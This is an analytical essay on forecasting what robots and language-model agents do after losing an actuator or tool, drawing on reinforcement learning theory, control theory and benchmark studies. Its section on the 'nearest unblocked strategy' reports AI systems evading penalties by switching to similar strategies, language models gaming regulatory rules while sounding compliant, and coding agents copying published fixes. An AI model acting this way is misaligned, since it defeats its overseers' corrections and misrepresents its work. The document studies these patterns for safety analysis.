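# Predicting what learned policies do when their actuators or tools are removed

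## Policies, actuators and what there is to predict

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) disabled the wheels of a four-legged robot while it was rolling. Commands to the wheels no longer had any effect, and after a short adjustment the robot began to walk.

Machines and software agents that run learned policies often find another way to do their task when they lose an actuator or a tool. It was easy to guess that a robot with legs would walk, but other cases are harder to predict. Anyone who has to vouch for such a system would want to know its new behaviour in advance. How far that is possible depends on what the system has lost, how it can adjust, and how much detail the prediction needs.

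### The decision problem

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward. An agent makes decisions, and its environment is everything else. At each step the agent receives a state (a description of the situation) and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a single number that scores the result. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* formalizes this as a Markov decision process, which consists of sets of states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state and reward given the present state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those probabilities, so the state has to include everything about the past that matters for the future.

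Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, write the transition function as P(s, a, s′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A policy maps what the agent observes to what it does; formally, it gives a probability for each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R is the reward at each step and the discount γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Sutton and Barto advise designers to specify in the reward what they want achieved, but not how to achieve it. Leaving the method open allows a new behaviour to appear when an old one stops working.

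One of the two examples used throughout is a robot dog such as the Unitree Go2, which has a hip, a thigh and a calf motor in each leg. Each motor is an actuator, a part that turns a command into physical motion or force. The state includes joint angles, joint speeds and the tilt of the body. Liu and colleagues trained a controller whose actions are lists of target joint positions, which a simpler, lower-level controller converts into torque. They rewarded it for matching a commanded velocity and penalized it for high torque and abrupt joint motion.

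The other example is a language model that serves the customers of an online shop, as in the benchmark *τ-bench* (2024). It acts through tools, which are functions it can call, for instance to look up or change an order. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the benchmark as a decision process. The hidden state consists of the shop's database and the customer's identity and wishes, and the agent can either call a tool or write a message to the customer. The reward, given at the end, is 1 if the database is identical to the correct one and the messages contain all the required information, and 0 otherwise.

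An agent's action space is the set of commands or calls that its designers list for it. Its reachable effects are the changes it can bring about in the world by any route, and they may go further than the list suggests. For example, a shop agent with no cancellation tool might tell the customer how to cancel on the website, so the order could still end up cancelled. A removal is the loss of an actuator or tool while the task stays the same, and a compensating strategy is the behaviour the agent uses to keep pursuing that task.

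### Kinds of loss

| Loss | What becomes of the command | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part missing | Nothing is there to carry it out, and the body has a new shape and weight | A leg cut off at the knee |
| Joint locked | The joint holds one angle whatever the command | A jammed knee |
| Motor unpowered | The joint gives way or swings freely | A burnt-out calf motor |
| Actuator moving against command | The actuator pushes by itself, possibly at full force | A misfiring thruster |
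| Tool absent from the list | The agent has no such call to make | A withdrawn refund function |
| Tool present but failing | The call goes out and brings back an error, a wrong result or nothing | A database that times out |

A robot must compensate differently for different physical losses, because a locked leg can still carry weight while an unpowered one folds. In *FT-WBC*, Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a robot dog with an arm on its back. The only faults in training were weakened and unpowered motors, but they also tested the controller with a locked joint. In the hardest task, placing an object on a table 90 cm high, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials with an unpowered motor and in 9 of 20 with a locked joint. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance. The training seems to have carried over, at least in part, to the locked joint.

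Papers use "locked" for different faults. Liu and colleagues "locked" the wheels in their experiment by setting the controller's gains to zero. A controller with zero gain commands no torque, so the result seems closer to an unpowered wheel. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "joint locking" for a position command that freezes for a limited time, after which the joint obeys again. The other five faults it injects into a robot hand are all partial: a restricted range, dropped commands, a weakened response, a delay and a constant offset. Real wear probably looks more like these than like the complete loss of an actuator.

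An actuator that moves against command is worse than a dead one, because the remaining actuators must use part of their force to cancel it. In *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, Bouvier and Ornik (2022) give an example from the International Space Station. After the Nauka module docked, a software failure fired its thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel. Bouvier and Ornik point out that earlier theory on actuator failure mostly dealt with locked or weakened actuators, so its results do not cover cases like this.

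Tools can become unavailable during normal operation. Under the draft specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, a server responds to each tool-list request with the tools currently available to that client. The list may change over time or be empty. Tools can also fail, in more varied ways. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) sort errors by how the agent should respond. It should repeat the call if the fault is temporary, correct the call if the error names a bad value, and stop and tell the user if, for example, it lacks permission. They leave another group unsorted because the right response can vary. For example, a missing file may call for trying another path or reporting the problem.

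### Why a dead motor differs from a deleted menu item

Chandak and colleagues, motivated partly by failing actuators, study decision problems in which only some actions are available at each step. The policy receives the set of available actions as an input and can choose only from that set. This model fits a tool that has disappeared from the list of available tools, but it fits a failed motor only if something detects the fault and that information reaches the policy.

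Sutton and Barto treat whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors. Under this definition, when the robot dog's calf motor dies, the action space stays the same but the transition function changes. The policy still issues a target angle for the calf many times a second, but the motor no longer responds. Deng and colleagues write the changed transition function as P_f, where *f* is the fault. Their policy never observes *f*. Its only evidence of the fault is the mismatch between the joint positions it commanded and those the joints reached.

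When an option is removed from a policy's list of choices, one can predict the result by asking what the policy would have chosen next in the same situation. This doesn't work for a dead motor, because the policy gives the same command as before and the body responds differently. The robot then drifts into situations that may never have come up in training, and the forecast has to cover what the policy does in them.

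A failing tool can resemble either case, depending on what the agent gets to read. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page separates tool errors, which the model reads, from protocol errors, which never reach it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, so they presumably detected the wrong values less often than the 58.8% suggests. These are not the strongest current models, and the figures may have changed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a problem that would remain with better models: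 common agent designs treat a tool's reply as an accurate account of what happened, but replies can be missing, late or inconsistent with the system's real state.

### Three kinds of responder

A frozen policy has fixed parameters and no memory long enough to adjust to a removal. Anyone with the parameters can compute the command it will give for an observation, or the probability of each command. It is harder to know how the damaged body and its surroundings will respond, so the obvious method is to simulate the motor failure. *Beyond Topology* (2025) does this for walking policies on the Go2, covering all 12 single-motor failures with 100 parallel simulations for each failure and training run. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, an earlier controller with no provision for faults failed immediately when a calf motor was dead or badly weakened.

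With in-context adaptation the parameters stay fixed as well, but the commands depend on remembered experience. Zhong and colleagues' own controller includes a module that reads the last few steps of joint data and identifies the faulty joint within about 0.05 seconds. Deng and colleagues leave the policy for the healthy hand unchanged and add a second network, with memory, that learns corrections to it. Language-model agents also adapt in context, with the conversation so far as their memory. As Woo and colleagues note, a tool failure reaches the model only as text in that history. Prediction becomes harder because behaviour ten seconds after the loss depends on everything that happened in between, including any stumbles. The forecaster has to follow whole runs rather than test the policy on isolated situations, and small early differences may make two runs diverge.

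Other systems search after damage, trying out behaviours and keeping one that works, or they retrain. The behaviour they end with may not exist anywhere in the system when the loss occurs. A forecaster of such a search has to predict which behaviours the system will try, how it will score them and when it will stop. The score matters because one that rewards distance covered does not favour a gentle gait over a violent one.

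Designers can avoid some of this by training the policy for losses they anticipate. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an agent that handles alarms, trained on examples with and without tools so that it could fall back on reasoning without them. With its tools disabled, it chose the right action in 97.4% of cases, the same as an agent set up without tools. The designers had, in effect, chosen how the agent would compensate, so there was less left to predict.

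### Four things to predict

The most basic prediction is whether the agent fails, and even that depends on how failure is defined. In training, Deng and colleagues counted a run as a success if the hand kept hold of the object and turned it at an average of at least 18 degrees per second. In evaluation, they required only 5 degrees per second over the ten seconds after the fault. Zhong and colleagues report staying upright and finishing the task separately. In the 90 cm task with a locked joint, their robot stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials and finished in 9. They attribute the lower completion rate to a module that stops the robot from leaning far enough to risk a fall.

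How well the agent does is a finer question, answered with a speed, an error rate or a completion time. The answer can vary between runs even when nothing has been removed. Kraishan found that two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A sensible forecast for such agents therefore gives a distribution over many runs, since even someone who fully understood the removal could not reliably predict a single run.

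An agent can reach the same level of performance with different strategies. A robot dog might cross a room at half speed by hopping on three legs or by dragging the fourth. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted language models' responses to a broken tool into five classes: switch to the designated substitute, use some other tool, retry, refuse, or anything else. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases, so always predicting that response would have been fairly accurate. GPT-4o did so in 42.3% of cases and used some other tool in 46.3%, so no fixed prediction would have been right even half the time, although the classes are very coarse. A better forecast would have had to use the details of each case.

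Side effects are the changes that the compensating strategy causes beyond the task. Suppose the shop agent calls a refund tool and the call times out. Woo and colleagues warn that a timeout does not establish that the operation failed, so a retry may pay the customer twice. The reward in *τ-bench* would catch a double refund, because the final database has to match the correct one, but it would miss a false promise to the customer, because its only other check is that the required information is present. Side effects are usually the hardest to predict because the forecaster needs to know the strategy and also to model parts of the world that the reward leaves out.

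This order usually holds, but not always. If a policy has only one possible substitute for a missing tool, its strategy may be easy to predict while its success remains uncertain. Still, evidence that settles one level often leaves the next unresolved, and a study that reports success rates may contain no information about side effects.

Side effects often matter most to the people who must approve a system, and the document they read is increasingly a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case sets out the safety objectives and the conditions under which the argument holds. It may rest on an inability argument, the claim that the system could not cause a given harm even if it tried.

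## What the mathematics of decisions says about removing actions

Decision theory gives exact results for the simple case where some actions are removed and the others work as before, unlike the remaining motors of a damaged robot. Even in this case, the results put bounds on what an agent could do much more than they predict what it will do.

### Three inequalities

Call the original action set A and the smaller one A′. Let J(π) be the expected discounted reward of a policy π from the start, and let H(π) be its expected harm, on any scale that attaches a number to what happens. Every policy that uses only actions in A′ was already possible under A, and it has the same consequences before and after the removal. The removal therefore shortens the list of possible policies and leaves J and H unchanged for those that remain. As long as every state still has at least one action, three things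 follow:

- The best achievable reward cannot rise: max J under A′ ≤ max J under A.
- The worst achievable harm cannot rise: max H under A′ ≤ max H under A.
- The least achievable harm cannot fall: min H under A′ ≥ min H under A.

People arguing that a system is safe are drawn to the limit on the worst harm, but the limit on the least harm shows how removing an action can backfire. For example, an agent that loses its tool for alerting a human operator may have no harmless way left to handle an emergency.

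If an optimal policy never used the removed actions, it stays optimal, because it is still available, its reward is unchanged, and no remaining policy can do better. The agent's behavior should therefore stay the same, unless it retrains and settles on a different policy with the same reward.

If every optimal policy used a removed action, the new optimal policy can be anything from the least to the most harmful of those that remain. For example, if the removed option had a reward of 10, one remaining option has a reward of 9 and all others have less, then the option with a reward of 9 becomes optimal, however harmful it is. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing the rewards of the remaining options, or at least their order.

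### A courier with two lifts

A robot courier has to take a parcel upstairs. It can use a lift next to the start, for a reward of 10. It can go down a corridor to a second lift, for a reward of 9, or 2 if that lift is out of order and the courier has to climb the stairs. Or it can drive up a ramp through a crowd, for a reward of 6 and a harm of 5. The other routes have a harm of 0, and the courier's reward does not include harm.

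| Situation | First lift | Corridor | Ramp | Best choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 10 | 9 | 6 | First lift | 0 |
| First lift out for a moment | – | 9 | 6 | Corridor | 0 |
| Both lifts gone for good | – | 2 | 6 | Ramp | 5 |
| First lift out, second works with probability p | – | 2 + 7p | 6 | Corridor if p > 4/7, ramp if p < 4/7 | 0 or 5 |

In the last row, the corridor yields 9 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p. That equals the ramp's 6 when p = 4/7, or about 57%. Two observers who agree about everything else would therefore make opposite forecasts if one thinks the second lift works 60% of the time and the other thinks 50%.

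All three inequalities hold when both lifts are removed. The best reward falls from 10 to 6, while the worst achievable harm stays at 5 and the least achievable harm stays at 0, because the stairs are still there. But the harm actually done rises from 0 to 5. The courier could always have harmed the crowd, but it had no reason to go near the crowd while a lift worked.

If the reward subtracted λ points per unit of harm, the ramp would be worth 6 − 5λ, and the courier would take the stairs for any λ above 0.8. A designer who tested the courier only with working lifts could not tell whether λ was large enough, because the courier would take the lift whatever λ was.

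### Actions that come and go

*Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose available actions vary at random. Its motivating example is online advertising, where an advertisement becomes unavailable when its campaign runs short of money. In the paper's model, each state has a fixed set of base actions, and a random subset of them is available on each visit.

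They proved that some optimal policy ranks the actions in each state and takes the highest-ranked one available. This works because an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it leads to, and neither part depends on which other actions are available now. If the corridor is better than the ramp when the first lift works, it is also better when the lift is out. For an agent with ten actions, a single ranking in each state covers all 1,023 possible non-empty sets of available actions.

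This is nearly the best case for a forecaster. Anyone who has the ranking can use it to predict the fallback for any temporary loss, and the next fallback if that one is lost too.

The ranking does depend on how often actions are available later. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, the agent can stay or move to the second, and either choice gives a reward of 1/2. In the second, it must return to the first, using either Up, for a reward of 1, or Down, for a reward of 0. Down is always available, but Up is available only with probability p. A planner that ignores availability always moves to the second state because it assumes it can use Up, but staying is better when p is below 0.5. Boutilier and colleagues also planned routes on a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area with an unreliable bridge. The less often the bridge was open, the more redundancy the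 optimal routes had. Travel times on these routes also rose more gradually than those for a planner that assumed every road was open.

The result assumes that the probability of an action being available can depend on the present state but not on anything earlier. Permanent removal violates this assumption, because an action that is missing today will also be missing tomorrow. Suppose the courier's ranking assumes that the second lift works 90% of the time. The corridor is then worth 8.3 and ranks above the ramp. If both lifts are permanently removed, a courier that keeps the old ranking drives down the corridor, finds the lift out and climbs the stairs, for a reward of 2 and no harm. A courier that knows about the loss and plans again takes the ramp, so in this example the better planner causes the harm.

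Boutilier and colleagues note that a separate literature covers permanent closures, including versions of the "Canadian Traveller Problem" of crossing a network with blocked roads, but that its solutions do not carry over to their model straightforwardly. One could restore the assumption by including in the state a record of which actions have been permanently removed, with a separate ranking for each possible record. Ten removable tools would give 1,024 records. But a forecaster interested in one particular removal needs only one new ranking, computed with that action deleted from every state.

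The old ranking sometimes still holds after a permanent loss. The limit on the best reward also applies to each remaining action's future, so a removal can lower the values of those actions but cannot raise them. If we follow the runner-up's plan to the end and it never needs the lost action, the runner-up keeps its value and stays ahead. The courier therefore takes the corridor even if the first lift is permanently out of service, provided the second still works.

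These results concern optimal policies, but a learned ranking may be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available*, Chandak and colleagues construct a two-state problem in which every reward is zero, so the true value of every action is zero. If a learner stores its value estimates in two numbers and learns repeatedly from a single experience in which one action was unavailable, its estimate for the other action diverges to minus infinity.

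### When close substitutes remain

It seems natural that losing an action should matter little if another does nearly the same thing. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, proved a bound of this kind. They were studying agents that gain actions over time, but the bound compares the best policy for a limited set with the best policy for all possible actions, so it can also be read as a bound on what a removal costs:

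v(μ\*) − v(π\*ₖ) ≤ γ ρ εₖ R_max / (1 − γ)²

Here v is the expected discounted reward from the start. The policy μ\* is the best one with every possible action, and π\*ₖ is the best one with the actions available after the k-th change. γ is the discount and R_max is the largest size a single reward can have, positive or negative. The bound treats each action as a point in a space of descriptions, such as the direction and length of a push. ρ is a limit on how fast the probabilities of the next state change as one moves through that space, and εₖ is the greatest distance from any action to its nearest available substitute. (The theorem's wording defines εₖ over pairs of available actions, but the proof needs the distance from any action at all.)

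The proof uses a mimic that follows the ideal policy but replaces each missing action with its nearest substitute. At each step, the mimic's next-state probabilities differ from the ideal policy's by at most ρεₖ. These differences add up over time, which gives one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The best policy with the available actions must do at least as well as the mimic.

The bound is loose. No two policies can differ in value by more than 2R_max/(1 − γ), so the bound adds information only if ρεₖ is below 2(1 − γ)/γ. For γ = 0.99 this threshold is about 0.02, on a scale where 2 means that the two actions never lead to the same state. The theorem is therefore useful for an agent that plans far ahead only if the removed actions have very close substitutes.

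In one of Chandak and colleagues' test problems, an agent in a maze has eight actuators around it, pointing in evenly spaced directions. It can switch each on or off, which gives 256 actions. If all the actuators push equally hard, an agent that loses only the action "east alone" can get the same result by switching on east, north and south together. If it loses the east actuator itself, it loses 128 actions. It can still move east by switching on north-east and south-east, but its strongest eastward push falls from about 2.4 times that of a single actuator to 1.4 times. The difference in effect between a lost action and its nearest substitute is therefore a better guide to how much the agent loses than the number of actions removed.

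The bound applies to reward and does not identify the new strategy. If harm also depends only on the state, the same proof shows that the mimic does nearly the same amount of harm as the old policy. So when the removed actions have close substitutes, the agent can carry on almost exactly as before, but it may do something else if that yields slightly more reward.

Some designs would make the mimic's behaviour more likely. Chandak and colleagues use a policy with two parts. The first picks a point in the space of descriptions, and the second maps that point to an available action. They suggest that after a removal this policy could select the action with the most similar effect, though they tested only additions. With such a policy, a forecaster could look up the substitute directly.

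### What a frozen policy does

A frozen policy does not replan when it loses an action. If it chooses from a list of actions, its designers can mask one by setting its probability to zero and scaling up the others until they sum to 1. Suppose the courier's policy picks the first lift with probability 0.90, the corridor with 0.07 and the ramp with 0.03. Masking the lift leaves a total of 0.10, so the corridor's probability becomes 0.07/0.10 = 0.70 and the ramp's becomes 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. The expected harm rises from 0.15 to 1.5.

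To mask an action, programmers usually replace its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the network turns scores into probabilities (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*). The ratios among the other actions' probabilities stay the same.

Other systems may handle a blocked choice differently. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) gives a general model. It adds to the usual decision process a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the policy and the state. Masking is one such function. Another would turn every blocked choice into doing nothing, so the courier would stand still 90% of the time. A forecaster has to know which rule the software applies. When a language model receives its list of tools as text, deleting a tool also changes the input,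 so simple rescaling may give the wrong probabilities.

Even when the forecast is exact, the resulting behaviour can be poor, because training does little to correct errors in small probabilities. With all routes open, swapping the courier's probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03 would lower its expected reward from 9.81 to 9.69. With the lift masked, the same swap would lower it from 8.1 to 6.9. The order of the two fallbacks matters ten times as much after the removal, but the policy learned that order beforehand, and with less experience because it rarely tried either one.

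Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a further reason for distrust. Their example is an agent that has to walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its probability there. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not yet reached. They proved for a simplified network that, before the first visit, the probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows during training. With ten actions and K = 3, it would fall from 0.1 to at most 0.005. The effect requires the network to represent visited and unvisited states similarly, and in deep networks they measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8. Entropy regularization, a training bonus for keeping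 choices varied, limits the fall but does not prevent it.

A policy may give an action a small probability because the action is bad in the current state, or because it was useless in the states the agent visited during training. After a removal, the agent may reach states it never visited in training, where it could need actions that were rarely useful before.

Frozen policies can even earn more reward after losing actions. The inequalities still hold, because they concern the best achievable reward and most trained policies earn less than that. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a small strategy game. On the largest map, only about 2 of the 576 squares an agent could select held a unit it could command. Agents trained with a mask over most of the invalid choices earned 40 points on every map. On all but the smallest map, agents trained with the full set of choices,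 with or without a penalty for invalid ones, averaged 1 point or less. When the researchers removed the mask from agents trained with it, the average on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, so those policies earned more with fewer actions. The masked actions were useless, though, so this is weak evidence about losing a useful tool.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a general rule for agents whose preferred course is blocked. If a penalty rules out the best option, the next best may be the most similar option that escapes the penalty. In one example, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. Its programmers penalize that, so it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug the penalty doesn't cover, then to paying humans to administer heroin. The argument is about penalties, but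 a large enough penalty on an action affects an optimal policy in the same way as deleting the action.

If "nearest" means nearest in value, the rule is true of any optimizer by definition, and it can't be used to predict anything until someone works out the values. The rule is useful for forecasting only if "nearest" means that the next strategy will resemble the old one in form or in how it works.

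The LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect this. The AI was attempting the blocked behaviour, so that behaviour probably had high value, and other high-value behaviours are likely to be close to it. This assumes that value changes gradually from one strategy to a similar one, much as Chandak and colleagues assume that effects change gradually from one action to a similar one. Suppose value changes by at most L per unit of distance. An option at distance d from X is then worth at least X's value minus Ld. The forecast is right only if every dissimilar option is worth less than the similar one, which this bound doesn't guarantee.

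In the courier example, the rule works when only the first lift fails, because the most similar option is the other lift, which is worth 9, compared with 6 for the ramp. When both lifts fail, the most similar remaining route is arguably the corridor with the stairs, but the courier takes the ramp. The rule tends to fail when one cause removes a strategy and the ones most like it, as a power cut would disable every lift.

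Arbital states preconditions that narrow the claim further. The agent must search for whatever meets its criterion, so the argument does not directly cover a frozen policy, whose fallback depends on the probabilities left over for its remaining actions. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square plays almost the same role. Finally, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. This condition fails in chess, where winning has an exact definition and designers don't have to keep patching the program's criterion for good play.

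In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximizing a goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but doubts that reasonable people would build such a system. According to the reply, the disagreement is about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Forecasting a compensating strategy therefore depends on how the particular system chooses its actions.

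Evidence from patched systems supports the rule in part. A comment on the LessWrong post describes Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for designing fleets in a naval wargame. Eurisko had damaged front-line ships swap places with warships held back as fuel tenders. After the organizers changed the rules so that swapping took longer, one of its new strategies was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet. Both strategies serve a similar purpose, dealing with damaged ships, but few people who knew only the first would have guessed the second.

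Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report a more systematic test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained language models in simulated regulatory systems and added a rule to close each loophole a model exploited. In five longer runs, later strategies often kept the mechanism of an earlier one while sounding more compliant with the new rules. They attribute this to the rules, many of which addressed the visible wording and left the mechanism intact. When they gave an untrained copy of the model the same growing list of rules, its answers stayed close to its original ones. "Nearest" therefore described the models still in training quite well, if it means nearest in mechanism. However, the setting was simulated, and another language model judged which strategies matched.

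*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which each fix tends to lead to gaming along dimensions that nobody was monitoring. The new strategy could look very different from the old one. The two accounts are compatible if blocking a strategy also blocks its easy variations, but then a forecaster has to know how much the block covers.

Patching can also reach a point where no more exploits are found. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes coding tasks in which agents looked up a published fix instead of working one out. The developers used a separate agent to search for such exploits, and it found many that the developers had not seen in training. They closed these and ran the agent again until it found no exploits in any of the environments. A stronger agent might still find one. But these were prepared environments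 with limited access, so a designer has some hope of listing the alternatives, unlike in the open world.

Even when the rule picks the right strategy, it doesn't predict the side effects. A strategy can be close to the old one in everything the reward measures but differ greatly in how much harm it does. If the courier's ramp had a reward of 9.5, it would be closer in value to the lift than the corridor is, but it would still run through the crowd.

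## Predicting a damaged machine from its physics

A damaged robot or aircraft has a continuous range of commands, whereas the courier had three routes with known rewards. But the machine also obeys equations of motion, which engineers often know well. A forecaster can use these equations to work out where the machine can still go, how much longer it will take, and which steady motions it can keep up. These limits apply to every policy, trained or hand-written, so the forecaster can work them out before looking at the policy.

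### What a machine can still reach

A cart on a straight rail has three motors, each of which can add up to 1 metre per second to its speed in either direction. After one second the cart can be anywhere within 3 metres of its start. This stretch of rail is its reachable set, the states it can get to in a given time. If one motor fails, the set shrinks to 2 metres on either side and every journey takes 1.5 times as long. The cart is still controllable, meaning that it can get to any point on the rail.

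For larger machines, engineers often write the motion as ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the list of commands. B describes how the commands change the state, and A describes how the state changes by itself. If the actuators have no limits, the machine is controllable when the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on cover every direction in which the state can change. Checking this condition is called the rank test. One actuator can control several quantities. For example, a motor that directly changes only a cart's speed also controls its position, because speed changes position.

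### An actuator that fights back

Now suppose one of the cart's three motors runs backwards at full power. A second motor has to cancel it, which leaves only the third to drive the cart at 1 metre per second, so journeys take three times as long. A cart with only two motors would move at half speed if one stopped working, but it might not move at all if one ran backwards. The International Space Station had a similar problem when the Nauka module's thrusters fired by themselves.

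Bouvier and Ornik call a machine resilient to such a fault if it can still reach every target from every start, whatever the faulty actuator does within its normal range. They assume a sensor on each actuator, so the response can depend on the faulty actuator's past and current outputs but not its future ones.

Their condition for linear systems uses the set Z of pushes that the working actuators can still provide after cancelling anything the faulty one might do. For the cart with three motors, Z runs from −1 to +1 metre per second. If Z contains at least a small push in every direction, the machine is resilient exactly when every eigenvalue of A has a real part of zero, so that its own motion neither grows nor decays exponentially. Growth could become too strong for the actuators to counter, and decay would pull the machine back from distant targets. Most systems fail this condition. If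 the machine only has to return to rest, decay does no harm, and real parts of zero or less are enough.

When Z doesn't cover every direction, resilience also requires that the rank test hold with Z in place of B and that, for each real eigenvector of A's transpose, Z contain a push with a positive component along it.

One example is the simplified fighter jet model in *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020). The model has four controls: the canards (small wings near the nose), two elevons on the main wings, and the rudder. Its numbers give each control's effect on the jet's rotation.

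| | Canards | Right elevon | Left elevon | Rudder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 | −4.242 | 4.242 | 1.487 |
| Pitch | 1.653 | −1.274 | −1.274 | 0.002 |
| Yaw | 0 | −0.281 | 0.281 | −0.882 |

If the canards move uncontrollably, the elevons can cancel their effect, because the elevons have a combined pitch effect of 2.548 and their roll effects cancel out. The elevons can't cancel an uncontrolled rudder, since their combined yaw effect is only 0.562. If one elevon moves uncontrollably, the other can cancel its roll, but their combined pitch effect then exceeds what the canards can counter. The jet is therefore resilient only to losing control of the canards, and a formal test on the matrix gives the same result.

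A dead rudder is a milder fault than a runaway one. The rank test on the three remaining controls shows that the jet is still controllable in this model. The elevons always produce roll and yaw in the same proportion, but the two can still be controlled separately because roll also affects yaw through A.

It also matters whether the controller can detect what the faulty part is doing. Bouvier and Ornik simulated the jet with randomly moving canards. A controller that used measurements of the canards' movement stopped the rotation, but a standard feedback controller without those measurements did not.

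Powerful actuators are the hardest to counter. A larger model of the same jet includes thrust vectoring, which steers by redirecting the engine's exhaust, and no combination of the other controls can counter it. Limiting thrust vectoring to 1.4% of its range made the jet resilient in speed, pitch and yaw, provided the engine's basic thrust never failed. With this limit, the undamaged jet would take much longer to reach its targets.

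### How much slower

A damaged machine that can still reach its target may take too long to be useful. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) compares the shortest time to reach the target without the fault to the shortest time under the faulty actuator's worst-case behavior. These times rarely have an exact formula, so the paper derives bounds for systems that settle by themselves.

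The method tracks a weighted distance d from the target. Suppose natural settling shrinks this distance at a rate of at most α, and the actuators can reduce it by at most a further β per second. Reaching the target then takes at least (1/α) ln(1 + αd/β). The upper bound has the same form but uses the slowest settling rate and a push that the actuators can guarantee in any direction. After a fault, only the pushes in Z count.

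Bouvier and Ornik tested the bounds on a model in which a central controller regulates the temperature of three offices. In one scenario, a worker overrides the controller by opening and closing a door and a window. Reaching the target temperature takes 42.5 seconds normally and up to 110.5 seconds with the worker's interference, or 2.6 times as long. The upper bound was 3.8 times as long. When the worker took over the central heating and cooling instead, the factor was 4.7 and the bound 9.3. The bounds held in both scenarios but were loose. They also apply only to the best possible response to the fault, so a learned policy could take longer than the upper bound.

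One can calculate which states a nonlinear machine can reach near its current state. Using a detailed model of the jet, Bouvier and Ornik found that without control of one elevon, it could still change its roll rate by up to 1.2 radians per second within 0.2 seconds.

### A quadcopter that loses a propeller

Equations of motion can also reveal the compensating strategy. The standard example is a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. In *Stability and control of a quadrocopter*, Mueller and D'Andrea (2014) analysed and then flew one with missing propellers.

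Number the rotors 1 to 4 around the body. Rotors 1 and 3 turn one way, and rotors 2 and 4 turn the other way. Rotor i produces an upward thrust fᵢ and a twisting torque κfᵢ on the body. With l as the distance from the centre to each rotor, the four rotors control four quantities:

- Total thrust: f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄
- Roll torque: l(f₂ − f₄)
- Pitch torque: l(f₃ − f₁)
- Yaw torque: κ(f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄)

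In an ordinary hover, the thrust equals the weight mg and all three torques are zero. If rotor 4 fails, f₄ = 0. Zero roll torque then requires f₂ = 0, and zero pitch torque requires f₁ = f₃, so rotors 1 and 3 each carry half the weight. But then the yaw torque is κmg instead of zero, so the three remaining rotors cannot meet all four conditions.

The drone has to give something up. Without enough thrust it falls, and without control of roll and pitch it tips over. Turning about the vertical axis costs neither height nor position, so yaw is the one to sacrifice. The body then spins faster and faster until air drag balances the torque. If the drag torque is γ times the yaw rate r, the final rate is

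r = κmg/γ

For Mueller and D'Andrea's half-kilogram drone this gives 30.1 radians per second, or nearly five turns per second.

This solution uses only two rotors, but rotor 2 can also provide thrust. If the body spins about an axis tilted slightly from its own vertical, the rotation produces a torque that can balance the torque from rotor 2's thrust. Mueller and D'Andrea describe this motion with eight equations in eleven unknowns. Setting the dead rotor's thrust to zero adds a ninth equation, and setting f₁ = f₃ adds a tenth. The designer can then choose one number, the ratio ρ = f₂/f₁.

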